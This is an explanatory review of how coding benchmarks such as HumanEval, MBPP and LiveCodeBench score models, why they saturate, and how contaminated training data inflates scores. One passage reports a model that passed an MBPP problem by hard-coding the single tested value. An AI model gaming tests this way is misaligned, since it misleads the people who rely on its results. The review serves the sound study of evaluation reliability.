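# Saturation and Contamination of Coding Benchmarks, from HumanEval to LiveCodeBench

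## How HumanEval and MBPP score code, and how models reached the ceiling

HumanEval and MBPP are benchmarks that researchers use to measure how well large language models write code. Each is a fixed set of short Python programming problems with a scoring rule that lets people compare models. OpenAI released HumanEval in July 2021 together with the model Codex, a separate version of which ran the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Google Research released MBPP, short for Mostly Basic Programming Problems, in August 2021.

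For about three years, HumanEval and MBPP were the standard benchmarks for code. Matton, Sherborne and colleagues wrote in *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024) that reporting scores on them had become "mandatory" for any model presented as competitive at programming. By then the best models solved about nine in ten HumanEval problems. The benchmark was nearing saturation, which means that the leading models' scores are too close to the attainable maximum to tell the models apart.

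### Grading by unit tests

The first problem in HumanEval shows how the grading works. The model receives the signature of a Python function called `has_close_elements`, which is the opening line that sets the function's name, its inputs (a list of numbers and a threshold) and its output type (True or False). The signature is followed by a docstring, a plain-English description of what the function should do. In this case, the function should check whether any two numbers in the list are closer to each other than the threshold, and the docstring includes two examples. The model writes the rest of the function, and a script runs it on inputs that were not in the prompt. In the copy of the problem in the documentation for EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, the first hidden test uses the list 1.0, 2.0, 3.9, 4.0, 5.0, 2.2 with a threshold of 0.3, and the correct output is True. The second test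 uses the same list with a threshold of 0.05, and the correct output is False.

A dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, pairs this problem with a correct program and a broken one. The correct program takes the absolute difference between every pair of numbers and compares it with the threshold. The broken one leaves out the absolute value. It passes the first test by luck, because 1.0 minus 2.0 is −1.0, which is below the threshold of 0.3, so the function returns True. But −1.0 is also below the second test's threshold of 0.05, so the function wrongly returns True again. A program that fails any test gets no credit for the problem.

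Earlier evaluations had mostly compared a model's code with the task's reference solution, using text-overlap measures such as BLEU. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), who introduced HumanEval in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, objected that two programs can behave identically but share little text. They found that the distributions of BLEU scores for correct and incorrect Codex programs on the same problem overlapped heavily.

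HumanEval has 164 problems, some comparable to simple software interview questions, with an average of 7.7 tests each. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because Codex was trained on code from 54 million public GitHub repositories, and GitHub already held solutions to problems from many existing sources. For instance, more than ten public repositories contained solutions to problems from Codeforces, a competition site whose problems formed part of the earlier benchmark APPS. The team acknowledged that writing a problem by hand does not guarantee that it is new.

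MBPP is larger and rougher than HumanEval. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers with basic Python knowledge to write a short problem statement, a solution and three tests, and allowed them to consult the internet. The resulting 974 problems have a median solution length of five lines. The team set aside 500 for testing, 374 for fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task), ten as prompt examples, and the rest for validation.

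Unlike HumanEval, MBPP puts its tests in the prompt, and a model can occasionally exploit them. One problem asks for a function that recognises Woodall numbers, an integer sequence. Only one of its three tests contains a Woodall number, 383, and Google's model wrote a function that returns True for 383 and False for everything else. Such cases were rare. Showing the model all three tests instead of one let it solve only three more problems, which suggests that it mostly ignored the tests.

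### Counting attempts: pass@k

A language model usually produces a different program each time it receives the same prompt, so its score depends on how many attempts it gets. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes every test, averaged over problems. Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves in one attempt.

Running exactly k attempts per problem gives a jumpy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead generated a larger number n of programs for each problem (200 in their case), counted the number c that passed, and calculated

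pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that k programs drawn at random from the n are all failures. Subtracting it from 1 leaves the probability of at least one success, and averaging over the problems gives the score.

Suppose a model writes ten programs for a problem and three pass. Then pass@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For pass@5, there are C(7, 5) = 21 ways to pick five failures out of C(10, 5) = 252 ways to pick any five, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252 = 0.917. The shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.30)⁵ gives 0.832. Chen and colleagues advise against it because its estimates are too low on average.

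Scores depend heavily on k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. The MBPP paper's headline figure of 59.6% counts a problem as solved if any of 80 attempts passed. The figure comparable to Codex's 28.8% is the share of individual attempts that passed, which was only about 17%.

### Scores from 2021 to 2026

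In 2021 GPT-3 solved none of the HumanEval problems and the open model GPT-J solved 11.4%. CodeGen, an open model from the following year, solved 32.9%. Scores then jumped to 73.2% with ChatGPT and 88.4% with GPT-4 (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023, *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*). In mid-2024 Matton and colleagues measured 90% for GPT-4o and 92% for Mistral Large. *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the most recent large comparison, lists 100% for a preview of Gemini 3 Pro.

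| Model (year of release) | HumanEval, pass@1 | MBPP, pass@1 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex 12B (2021) | 28.8% | – | Chen and colleagues |
| Google's 137B model (2021) | – | about 17% | Austin and colleagues |
| CodeGen 16B (2022) | 32.9% | – | Liu and colleagues |
| ChatGPT (2022) | 73.2% | – | Liu and colleagues |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 88.4% | – | Liu and colleagues |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 90% | 80% | Matton and colleagues |
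| Mistral Large (2024) | 92% | 74% | Matton and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1 (2025) | 97.0% | 92.6%* | Yang and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 98.8% | 96.8%* | Yang and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Pro preview (2025) | 100.0% | 71.2%* | Yang and colleagues |

*On a trimmed version of MBPP, without many of its faulty problems.

These rows come from different set-ups, which affect the scores. Matton and colleagues report 82% for GPT-4, six points below the figure from Liu and colleagues, and that difference is larger than the gap between most leading models. Gemini 3 Pro scores 71.2% on MBPP, while the smaller Gemini 3 Flash scores 92.3%. The lower Pro score looks more like the result of a mismatch between the model's output format and the grading script than a lack of skill.

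Scores levelled off lower on MBPP than on HumanEval, even though MBPP's problems are, if anything, shorter and simpler. None of the 28 models that Matton and colleagues tested in 2024 scored above 80% on it. The problems themselves are part of the reason.

Researchers still use both benchmarks in 2026. *daVinci-LLM* (2026), a study of pretraining, includes them in its evaluation suite. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) uses them to study how models repair their own code, though it acknowledges that people consider them "relatively easy by 2025 standards". *SEAL* (2026) uses HumanEval as an example of a saturated benchmark in need of revival. It is less clear whether the leading laboratories still report either score. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) notes that a modern release comes with results on 40 or more benchmarks, so an old test could easily still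 be among them. But the recent figures above for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models come from another developer's comparison table, so they don't show that the three companies still publish such scores themselves.

### Noise near the ceiling

HumanEval has 164 problems, so each is worth 0.61 percentage points. Small differences in score therefore come from only a few problems, and sampling error makes them even less reliable. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's problems as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar problems. If a model solves a share p of n problems, the standard error of its score is √(p(1−p)/n). At 90% on HumanEval, this is 2.3 points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 85% to 95%. Mistral Large's two-point lead over GPT-4o in 2024 is well within that margin of error.

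HumanEval tests every model on the same 164 problems, and models tend to fail the same ones. When an analyst compares two models problem by problem, some of the luck in the choice of problems therefore affects both equally and cancels. In Miller's notation, the variance of the difference between the two scores shrinks by twice their covariance. Averaging over several attempts per problem also reduces the noise from randomness in a model's output.

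*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calculates how large a gap between two HumanEval scores must be to be significant at the 5% level, for models that solve about half the problems. The gap must be 11 points if the scores are treated as independent, 8 if the models are compared problem by problem, and between 2 and 4 if the comparison also uses repeated attempts. Few people who quote HumanEval scores use either method, and tables of published totals don't contain the per-problem results they would need.

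Wang also suggests, as a rule of thumb for single-attempt results, that the standard error of the difference between two models compared problem by problem is about the same as that of one model's score. For two models near 90%, this implies that a gap must reach about 4.6 points, or seven to eight problems, to be statistically significant. Above 95%, there is hardly room for such a gap. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 are three problems apart in the 2026 table. Even if they differed on only those three problems, a three-to-none split would arise by chance one time in four. At 100%, the standard error formula breaks down and gives zero, even though a model with a true success rate of 98.2% would solve all 164 problems about one time in twenty.

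### Faulty problems and weak tests

Adding more problems to HumanEval and MBPP would reduce sampling error, but not the error caused by flawed problems and tests. These flaws can lower a score, when a capable model fails because a description is ambiguous, or raise it, when a wrong program passes because the tests check too little.

Austin and colleagues found that many MBPP problem descriptions were ambiguous. One problem asks for "the number of squares in a rectangle" without saying what counts as a square. Others use unusual function signatures, or have tests that depend on a step the description never mentions, such as converting a decimal number to a whole one. The team checked and edited 426 problems by hand, and later work calls this subset the sanitized version. On 100 problems that appear in both versions, the 137B model solved 63% of the originals and 79% of the edited ones within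 80 attempts. Because the model was the same, the 16-point gain reflects the changes to the wording and tests, along with some run-to-run variation.

In *MHPP*, a paper that proposes a harder set of Python problems, Dai, Lu and colleagues (2024) examined the mistakes that stronger models such as GPT-4 made on MBPP. They traced 18.82% of those mistakes to faulty test items, with 10.59% due to unclear descriptions and 8.23% due to missing constraints or wrong test cases. For a model that scores 80%, that would explain about four of the missing twenty points. So faulty items lowered the ceiling on MBPP, but they probably do not account for most of the shortfall in 2024. Newer models score above 90% on the trimmed version, which is consistent with this, since both the models and the problems had improved by then.

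Weak tests have the opposite effect. Austin and colleagues describe a problem that asks for a function to remove the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. No test used a string with more than two occurrences, and every program their best model wrote deleted all occurrences. The team then wrote harder tests for 50 problems. The model had solved 33 of these under the original tests, and 29 of the 33 remained solved under the harder ones, which suggests that about 12% of its apparent solutions were wrong.

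Liu and colleagues turned this kind of check into an automatic procedure called EvalPlus and applied it to all of HumanEval. It has three steps:

1. ChatGPT receives a problem's gold solution and some of the existing test inputs, along with a request for difficult new ones. This yields around 30 seed inputs per problem.
2. A program mutates the seeds according to their type. It adds or subtracts 1 from a whole number, removes or repeats an item in a list, cuts a piece out of a string, and so on. Valid results go back into the pool for further mutation, up to about 1,000 new inputs per problem. For 83 problems the team also wrote explicit conditions, such as "n must be positive", to filter out inputs that the function was never meant to handle.
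3. The grader runs the model's program and the gold solution on every input. If the outputs differ anywhere, the model's program fails.

The third step only works if the gold solutions are right, and 18 of HumanEval's 164 were defective. One was supposed to check whether a date is valid. A missing pair of brackets made it reject 31 December 1999, and none of the original tests had exposed the mistake. Liu and colleagues rewrote all the gold solutions. The resulting benchmark, HumanEval+, has an average of 764 tests per problem. (They also distilled a version with about 16 tests per problem that catches nearly as many errors.)

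Scores dropped for almost every model. GPT-4 fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, a loss of twenty problems, and ChatGPT fell from 73.2% to 63.4%. The paper's abstract reports larger reductions, up to 28.9%, but these are percentages of the original score, not percentage points. Sampling noise cannot explain the drops, because the original and extra tests grade the same programs.

The changes in ranking are less certain. Two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, had scored no better than ChatGPT on HumanEval but moved ahead of it on HumanEval+, with 64.6% and 67.1%. Liu and colleagues present this as a correction of the ranking. But the two models led by only two and six problems, and by Wang's rule of thumb, a gap at this score level needs to be about seven points, or twelve problems, to be distinguishable from chance. It's safer to say that the original tests could not rank the three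 models and that HumanEval+ did not firmly rank them either.

The EvalPlus team later did the same for MBPP. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of evalplus*, which reproduces the project's release notes, the team started from the sanitized subset, removed ill-formed problems to leave 399, corrected wrong gold solutions and raised the average number of tests per problem from 3.1 to 108.5. In April 2024, EvalPlus cut MBPP+ again, to 378 problems, because some of the tests inherited from MBPP were wrong. The team also improved its answer checking and told users to expect pass@1 to rise by about four points.

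These repairs made the scores more trustworthy and, at least for a while, gave models some room to improve again. In the 2026 comparison by Yang and colleagues, the best score on HumanEval+ is 94.5%, higher than the best score on the original HumanEval in 2024. The best score on MBPP+ is still 83.9%, though given the benchmark's history, flawed problems may again explain some of the shortfall.

More tests catch wrong programs that used to pass, but they don't address leakage, the appearance of benchmark problems in training data. HumanEval+ keeps the same 164 descriptions, so a model that has memorised a correct solution will still pass when there are 764 tests instead of eight.

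## Evidence that benchmark problems leaked into training data

Researchers also call this leakage "contamination", a term that covers reworded problems and solutions as well as exact copies. Contamination makes a model's score a poorer guide to how it would do on new problems. Writing HumanEval's problems by hand offered little lasting protection, because people have copied both benchmarks widely since their release.

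### Three routes

Matton and colleagues at the AI company Cohere describe three ways a benchmark can influence a model before anyone tests the model on it.

The simplest way for benchmark problems to leak is direct copying, because developers scrape training data from sites such as GitHub. In one study, a search of GitHub found every HumanEval prompt at least 43 times, with a median of 99. These counts show that the material was easy to pick up, but not that a particular model trained on it. The same study found a more direct sign in an unnamed commercial system, which returned code identical to HumanEval's gold solution even when the prompts were shortened so that the task was ambiguous. Problems can also enter training data when outside testers run the benchmark through a company's service and the company later trains on a sample of user prompts.

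Benchmark problems can also leak through synthetic data. Developers often train one model on programming problems and solutions written by another, and some of these may closely resemble the tests. Matton and colleagues found that evol-instruct, a popular synthetic set of 110,000 examples, contains examples that closely resemble most HumanEval prompts. When they added evol-instruct to the fine-tuning data of Cohere's model Command R, its HumanEval score rose by 9 points and its MBPP score by 2. Its score did not change on LBPP (Less Basic Python Problems), a set of 161 new problems the team had commissioned.

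This pattern fits leakage, but the model may instead have become better at short, interview-style exercises without improving on LBPP's harder problems. There are a limited number of such exercises, and a large synthetic set may cover most of them. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell the two explanations apart. Sampling error could also have hidden a real gain of several points on LBPP, since the standard error of a change there is nearly four points by Wang's rule of thumb.

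The last route is model selection, which needs no leaked data. A developer saves many versions of a model during training and picks one to release. Picking the version with the best HumanEval score favours versions that happen to do well on those 164 problems, and luck on five problems can add three points. This is overfitting to the benchmark, because the gain does not carry over to comparable new problems. Matton and colleagues liken it to p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many analyses and reports the one that gives a significant result. They have no records of laboratories selecting models this way, only indirect evidence from models that rank higher on HumanEval than on LBPP.

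### Searching the training data

A stronger test is to look inside the training data, which is possible only for models whose developers have published it. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched two public collections. One was the Pile, a general text collection that includes code from GitHub and served to train the models Pythia and CodeGen-NL. The other was the Stack, a three-terabyte collection of source code used to train StarCoderBase. Their search had three steps:

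1. Take a problem's gold solution and slide a window of the same length through the training files, one character at a time. At each position, calculate the edit distance, which is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, and convert it into a similarity score with a maximum of 100. Keep the 500 closest matches.
2. Compare those 500 with the gold solution using Dolos, a tool for catching plagiarism in students' code. Dolos converts each program into a syntax tree, which records the program's structure and ignores variable names and indentation. It then scores the overlap between the trees, again up to 100.
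3. Use the higher of the two scores.

Each measure catches cases that the other misses. One file in the Stack contained an MBPP solution with nearly every line commented out. It scored 91 on edit distance but 0 on structure, because comments are not part of a program's syntax tree. Another file had the same structure as an MBPP solution but different names, and scored 79 on edit distance and 93 on structure.

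Riddell and colleagues counted a problem as seen if its score was 100. By this standard, the Pile contained 12.2% of HumanEval's solutions and 3.6% of MBPP's, while the Stack contained 18.9% and 20.8%.

Models did much better on the problems they had seen. The largest StarCoderBase model, with 15.5 billion parameters, solved 20 of the 31 HumanEval problems with a match in the Stack (64.5%) and 30 of the other 133 (22.6%), for an overall score of 30.5%. If it had solved the matched problems at the same rate as the others, it would have scored 22.6%, so exact matches explain at most about eight points of its score.

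Leakage may explain less of the score gap between seen and unseen problems than it appears to, because the seen problems could be easier. Code that appears word for word in a large collection is often short and common. The HumanEval problems with such matches include returning the length of a string and adding two numbers.

CodeGen-NL was not trained on the Stack, so its scores give an idea of how hard the MBPP problems seen in the Stack are for a model without that exposure. The 16-billion-parameter version scored 11.5% on those 104 problems and 19.6% on all 500, so they were, if anything, harder than average for it. StarCoderBase scored 71.2% on the same 104 problems and 33.8% on the rest. Difficulty therefore cannot explain StarCoderBase's higher score on the 104 problems, and prior exposure is the most likely cause.

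The same check hardly works on HumanEval. Of the 20 problems with a match in the Pile, 16 also had a match in the Stack, so the training data for both groups of models contained nearly the same problems. CodeGen-NL scored 60% on those 20 problems and 8.3% on the others, while StarCoderBase scored 80% and 23.6%. These gaps could come from leakage, the 20 problems being easier, or both.

Some of the matches are also false. Dolos gave a score of 100 to a match between a function that returns the last digit of a number (`n % 10`) and one that shifts a number's bits (`b << 1`). Errors like this inflate the counts. But the search also misses leaks, because it looks for only one correct solution per problem and covers only part of each collection.

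Even a true match does not guarantee that a model will recall the answer, because the model still has to connect the code it has seen with the problem description. One MBPP problem asks for the sum n + (n−2) + (n−4) and so on. Its solution had at least ten matches in the Stack, yet StarCoderBase wrote a loop that added up every whole number below n.

### Why the estimates differ

Published estimates of leakage range from almost nothing to about two-thirds of a benchmark, mainly because researchers searched for different things in different places.

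| Source | What they searched for | Where | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riddell and colleagues | Gold solutions, score of 100 | GitHub part of the Pile | 12.2% | 3.6% |
| Riddell and colleagues | Gold solutions, score of 100 | Python part of the Stack | 18.9% | 20.8% |
| Dai and colleagues | Problem descriptions, similarity above 0.7 | The web, through Bing | – | 65.4% |

The figure from Dai and colleagues measures how much of MBPP's wording is available online. They searched Bing for each problem description and counted a page as a match if its token-level similarity exceeded 0.7. Many of the problems appeared on tutorial sites such as GeeksforGeeks, which is unsurprising because MBPP's crowdworkers were allowed to consult the internet. But a matching page may never have entered a model's training data, and it may not include the solution. MBPP's descriptions are also only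 about 16 words long, so two people independently asking for the same simple function could easily produce a match.

The share of HumanEval problems that Riddell and colleagues count as appearing in the Stack also depends on the similarity threshold. It rises from 18.9% at a score of 100 to 39.6% above 90 and 63.4% above 80.

In *The Stack*, Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) searched their dataset for exact copies of the prompts. In its largest version, they found HumanEval prompts in 338 Python files but an MBPP prompt in only one. Riddell and colleagues nevertheless found matches for 104 MBPP solutions in the Stack. The difference suggests that most of those matches came from programmers writing the same common functions as the crowdworkers, or copying them from the same websites, and few from copies of MBPP.

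Kocetkov and colleagues also ran a rare direct test by removing the affected files and retraining their models. The HumanEval score with 100 attempts per problem fell from 37.0% to 36.0% on one version of the dataset and rose from 44.0% to 45.5% on another. However, the models had only 350 million parameters, and the team suspected that small models memorise little. The test also left reworded copies in the training data.

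Most other coding benchmarks appear to have leaked less. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025) examined 83 software engineering benchmarks and found average leakage of 4.8% for Python benchmarks, 2.8% for Java and 0.7% for C and C++.

### Why filters miss reworded problems

Developers try to decontaminate their training data, usually with a filter that looks for strings of text it shares with a benchmark. OpenAI treated a shared run of 13 words or tokens as contamination for GPT-3, and a shared run of 50 characters for GPT-4. Such filters catch exact copies but struggle with code, because renaming the variables changes the text but not the program. The Stack had already been filtered for strings from both benchmarks when Riddell and colleagues searched it.

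Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* that rewritten benchmark problems can get past a string filter and still raise scores. They had a language model rewrite HumanEval's problems with different names, coding style and implementation, and kept only the versions that the filter did not flag. They then fine-tuned CodeLlama, an open model from Meta, on the results. The 13-billion-parameter version's score on the original HumanEval rose from 36.0% to 81.1%. Training instead on solutions translated into C raised the score to 48.2% from the same baseline.

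The team also tested several filters on 200 pairs of problems, half of them reworded copies and half random pairs. A filter that looked for shared runs of ten words caught every exact copy but none of the reworded ones. Comparing embeddings, which are numerical representations of a text's meaning, worked well for reworded Python but poorly for translations into C. The best method used embeddings to find the closest candidates and then asked GPT-4 whether each was the same problem.

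With this method, the team found reworded versions of 31 HumanEval problems in a four-gigabyte sample of the Stack and 21 in CodeAlpaca, a synthetic dataset generated by an OpenAI model. One HumanEval problem asks for the sum of the numbers from 1 to n, and its reference solution is a single line. CodeAlpaca contains a reworded version with a solution that uses a loop. It is debatable whether this is a leak, since thousands of programming courses set the same exercise, but a model trained on CodeAlpaca has still trained on a problem equivalent to one in the benchmark.

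The jump to 81.1% is an extreme case, because the model trained on a reworded version of the whole benchmark. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a smaller effect for maths and science. A model averaged 42.5% after training on 15,000 clean examples, and 53.3% after training on about 10,000 clean examples mixed with three copies of six benchmarks. A model trained on 1.2 million clean examples did better than both, at 61.2%.

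Deleting the reworded problems from a benchmark may not be enough to correct its scores. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, fine-tuned models on reworded versions of benchmark problems. Scores also rose on held-out problems from the same benchmark, but not on related benchmarks. Fine-tuning on examples that were only on similar topics had no such effect. The models seem to have learned something specific to each benchmark, which would also explain why evol-instruct could help with HumanEval and not with LBPP.

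### Models with secret training data

Most leading developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders look for signs of leakage in a model's behaviour. In *The Fault in our Stars*, Siddiq, Dristi and colleagues (2024) generated 20 programs per HumanEval problem with each of five models and used a clone detector to compare them with the benchmark's reference solutions. GPT-3.5 produced near-copies for up to 32 of the 164 problems, and StarCoder for up to eight. They concluded that GPT-3.5 and another model, CodeGen-2.5, were contaminated and that StarCoder was not.

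Neither conclusion is secure. The detector ignored clones shorter than five lines, and many of the matches that Riddell and colleagues found were one-liners. StarCoder solved only 3.5% of the problems in these runs, so it wrote few correct programs that could have matched. A stronger model will naturally write more code that resembles a good reference answer. When the team corrected the spelling and formatting of the prompts, GPT-3.5's near-copies increased from 32 to 42, which would be unexpected if the original wording had triggered memorized answers.

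Newer detection methods also have limits. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) measures how a model's predictions change when the prompt includes other examples from the same dataset. Scores above 80% suggest likely contamination, but training on reworded or closely related data also raises the score. *No Memorization, No Detection* (2026) reports that, in small models, contamination can be detected from outputs only when memorisation passes a threshold. A model that has benefited from leaked problems without memorising them could therefore go undetected.

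### Rankings, and problems that change

Leakage matters less for comparing models if it raises all their scores equally. Riddell and colleagues found that removing the problems seen in training did not change the order of their models. But they compared only three model families, and the largest StarCoderBase model had scored about twice as high as its nearest rival on both benchmarks, so only a very large effect could have changed that order.

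Matton and colleagues compared 28 models and found that some ranked differently on HumanEval and LBPP. Mistral Large fell from first on HumanEval to fifth on LBPP, and Claude 3 Haiku fell from eighth to fourteenth. Haiku's drop means little, because eight models in that part of the LBPP table scored within six points of each other, and a gap has to be about seven or eight points to be distinguishable from chance. Mistral Large's drop is more substantial, because it went from two points ahead of GPT-4o on HumanEval, effectively a tie, to 13 points behind it on LBPP.

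That could be a sign of leakage or overfitting, but LBPP is also much harder. Its writers had to come up with problems that a strong Cohere model could not solve, and most models solved fewer than half of them. Harder problems can separate two models that are tied on easy ones, even if neither has seen the test. Across all 28 models, LBPP scores still correlated strongly with scores on the older benchmarks.

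To separate leakage from difficulty, researchers need new problems that are as hard as the old ones. *DyCodeEval* (Chen, Pusarla and Ray, 2025) generates them by having a language model invent a setting, such as banking or healthcare, and rewrite an existing problem's description to fit it. For example, a request to split a string into words becomes a task for the developer of a recommendation system who needs to process social media posts. The algorithm stays the same, so the original solution and tests still apply. The language model also checks the new versions and rejects any that have changed the task.

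To test this, the team deliberately trained a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on leaked problems. With three attempts per problem, its score on the original problems rose from 22% to 82%. On rewritten problems, with a different version for each attempt, its score fell from 17% to 13%, which shows that the model had learned the answers but become slightly worse at solving the problems.

They then applied the method to publicly available models. Most scored somewhat lower on the rewritten problems, in line with a common trend. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model from Alibaba, fell outside the expected range on both HumanEval and MBPP, which the team interprets as possible contamination. Small drops are harder to interpret because the rewritten descriptions sometimes contain confusing extra detail, and about 5% of those the team checked by hand did not match the original task.

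Guan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Benchmark Still Useful?*, took tests of how well models understand existing code and altered each program's text without changing what it does. All ten models they tested did significantly worse, and some changed places in the ranking. These results could reflect leakage, or the altered programs may have been harder to read.

Rewriting also keeps the same underlying tasks, so it may not remove the benchmark-specific advantage that Spiesberger and colleagues found. A cleaner test uses problems people wrote after a model's training data was collected, and some models' scores drop sharply on those.

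## How LiveCodeBench tests models on problems newer than their training data

A model cannot have memorised the answer to a problem written after its training cutoff, the date of the latest material in its training data. Programming contests publish new, dated problems every week, so researchers can score a model separately on problems published before and after its cutoff. This is called time-segmented evaluation. If the score falls sharply at the cutoff, the training data probably included some of the older problems.

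The first such tests were informal. In March 2023 Horace He reported on Twitter that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten of the easiest pre-2021 problems on the contest site Codeforces, and none of ten recent ones. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) followed this up in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, using about 8,100 Codeforces problems and a smaller set from Project Euler, a site for mathematical puzzles. They counted how often each problem's name appeared on GitHub and checked whether the count predicted GPT-4's success. For problems from before the cutoff of September 2021, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the count went with 4.5% higher odds of passing a test on Codeforces and 47.8% higher odds of a right answer on Project Euler. For later Codeforces problems the effect was zero, give or take 1.4%. Popularity on GitHub should not make only the older problems easier,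 so exposure during training is the most likely explanation. GPT-4 solved none of the 73 later Project Euler problems, so they add little evidence about whether the count predicts success.

### How the benchmark works

LiveCodeBench turns this kind of study into a benchmark that keeps adding problems. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes 612 problems published between May 2023 and August 2024. Most of the paper's detailed results use the 511 problems available by May 2024. Of these, 267 come from AtCoder (a Japanese contest site), 235 from LeetCode (a site for practising interview questions) and nine from Codeforces.

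A program downloads each new problem and stores its description, tests, contest date and, where available, a correct solution. Keyword filters remove problems that a script cannot grade by comparing outputs, such as those with several correct answers. The team also leaves out problems that would be too hard for almost every model, since scores of zero, like saturated scores, don't distinguish between models. GPT-4's Codeforces rating at the time was 392, in the bottom 5% of contestants, so the team took AtCoder problems only from its beginners' contests and Codeforces problems only from the two lowest divisions. It also sorted the problems into easy, medium and hard.

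AtCoder publishes its hidden tests, but LeetCode does not. For LeetCode problems, the LiveCodeBench team asked GPT-4-Turbo to write small programs that generate test inputs, some random and some designed to catch typical mistakes or slow solutions. They checked the inputs by running correct human solutions on them. Problems have 17 tests on average, because scores changed little beyond about 20 tests.

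Jain and colleagues calculate pass@1 from ten programs per problem. To compare models fairly, an evaluator picks a start date for the problems that is later than every model's training cutoff, using the release date for any model whose developer has not published a cutoff. The team used September 2023 as the start date for its main comparison, which left 349 problems.

The benchmark also tests more than writing code from a description. One problem gives a list of numbers and asks how many entries belong to the most frequent values. For the list 1, 3, 3, 4, 4 the answer is 4, because 3 and 4 each appear twice. The team uses problems like this in four scenarios:

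- **Code generation:** the model writes a program from the description.
- **Self-repair:** if the program fails, the model sees the error and tries again. A program that returns 2 here has counted the most frequent values but forgotten to multiply by how often they appear.
- **Code execution:** the model reads a working program and predicts what it returns for a given input.
- **Test output prediction:** the model reads only the description and an input, and works out the correct answer.

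Models that did well in one scenario usually did well in the others, with correlations above 0.88, but the size of the gaps between models varied by scenario. Error messages raised GPT-4-Turbo's score on medium problems from about 24% to 37%, but Gemini Pro's only from 8.5% to 9.4%.

### Scores before and after the cutoff

DeepSeek-Base-33B, an open code model released in autumn 2023, had the largest drop. It solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and about 0% of those from September. Codestral, a code model from Mistral, scored 36.5% on problems published up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones. GPT-4o's LeetCode scores fell after its training cutoff in late 2023. GPT-4-Turbo and Mistral Large showed no significant change over time.

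Jain and colleagues report a drop in performance after April 2024 for a model they label "Claude-3s", but also write that the Claude 3 models show no significant change. Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, so Claude 3 could not have been trained on problems from April, and the model that dropped was probably a later Claude.

Some of these differences could be noise, because a two-month window contains only about 40 LeetCode problems. For a model that solves half of them, the difference between two windows has a standard error of about 11 points, so only gaps of 22 points or more are clearly distinguishable from chance. DeepSeek's drop is well above that. With about 18 LeetCode problems a month, chance alone would produce it less than once in ten thousand times. But its score of zero exaggerates how weak the model was, since it averaged 13.9% across all three sites on problems from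 September 2023 onwards. Codestral's eight-point drop is far less certain. Its standard error is roughly four points, which puts it at the edge of statistical significance.

A drop could also mean that the problems became harder. Difficulty can drift from month to month, and labels such as "easy" and "medium" are too coarse to correct for it fully. Huang, Lin and colleagues handled this in *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators* (2023) by splitting nearly 5,000 Codeforces problems into three bands by numerical difficulty and comparing GPT-4's results on older and newer problems within each band.

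The timing of the score drops in LiveCodeBench is the best evidence that harder problems didn't cause them. A harder run of LeetCode contests in September 2023 should have lowered every model's score that month. Instead, DeepSeek's score fell in September, GPT-4o's held until about November, and GPT-4-Turbo's stayed level. Each drop came close to the model's cutoff or release date. DeepSeek's developers had noticed that their models did better on LeetCode contests from July and August, and acknowledged that contamination was possible.

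AtCoder scores stayed roughly flat for every model, including those that dropped on LeetCode, so the LeetCode drop was not part of a general decline on newer problems. But flat scores do not prove that AtCoder problems were absent from the training data, because a model can be trained on a problem without learning to solve it. A plausible reason for the difference is that people discuss and copy LeetCode solutions more widely, since they use the site to prepare for job interviews, but Jain and colleagues did not test this.

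### What a publication date cannot rule out

Time-segmented evaluation depends on knowing a model's training cutoff, which developers often describe loosely. A published date may cover only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, while later stages use newer data. GPT-4's developers acknowledged that its training included a small amount of material from after its cutoff. If the true cutoff is later than the stated one, some problems counted as unseen may have been in the training data.

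OpenAI researchers took more care to avoid contamination in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). They tested their model o1 on Codeforces contests held after the cutoff for both pretraining and reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. They also searched the training data for similar problems. o1 reached a rating of 1673, better than 89% of contestants, compared with 808 for GPT-4o. Outsiders cannot repeat the check because they don't have the training data or the exact cutoff dates.

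A new problem may also closely resemble old ones, because contest writers reuse standard techniques. Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on reworded problems also raises scores on other problems from the same benchmark, which suggests that practice on old LeetCode problems could help with new ones. It is debatable whether this should count against a model, since human contestants also prepare by solving past problems and learn useful techniques that way. But a high score on new contest problems is then evidence of skill at contest problems, and weaker evidence of skill at unfamiliar kinds of programming.

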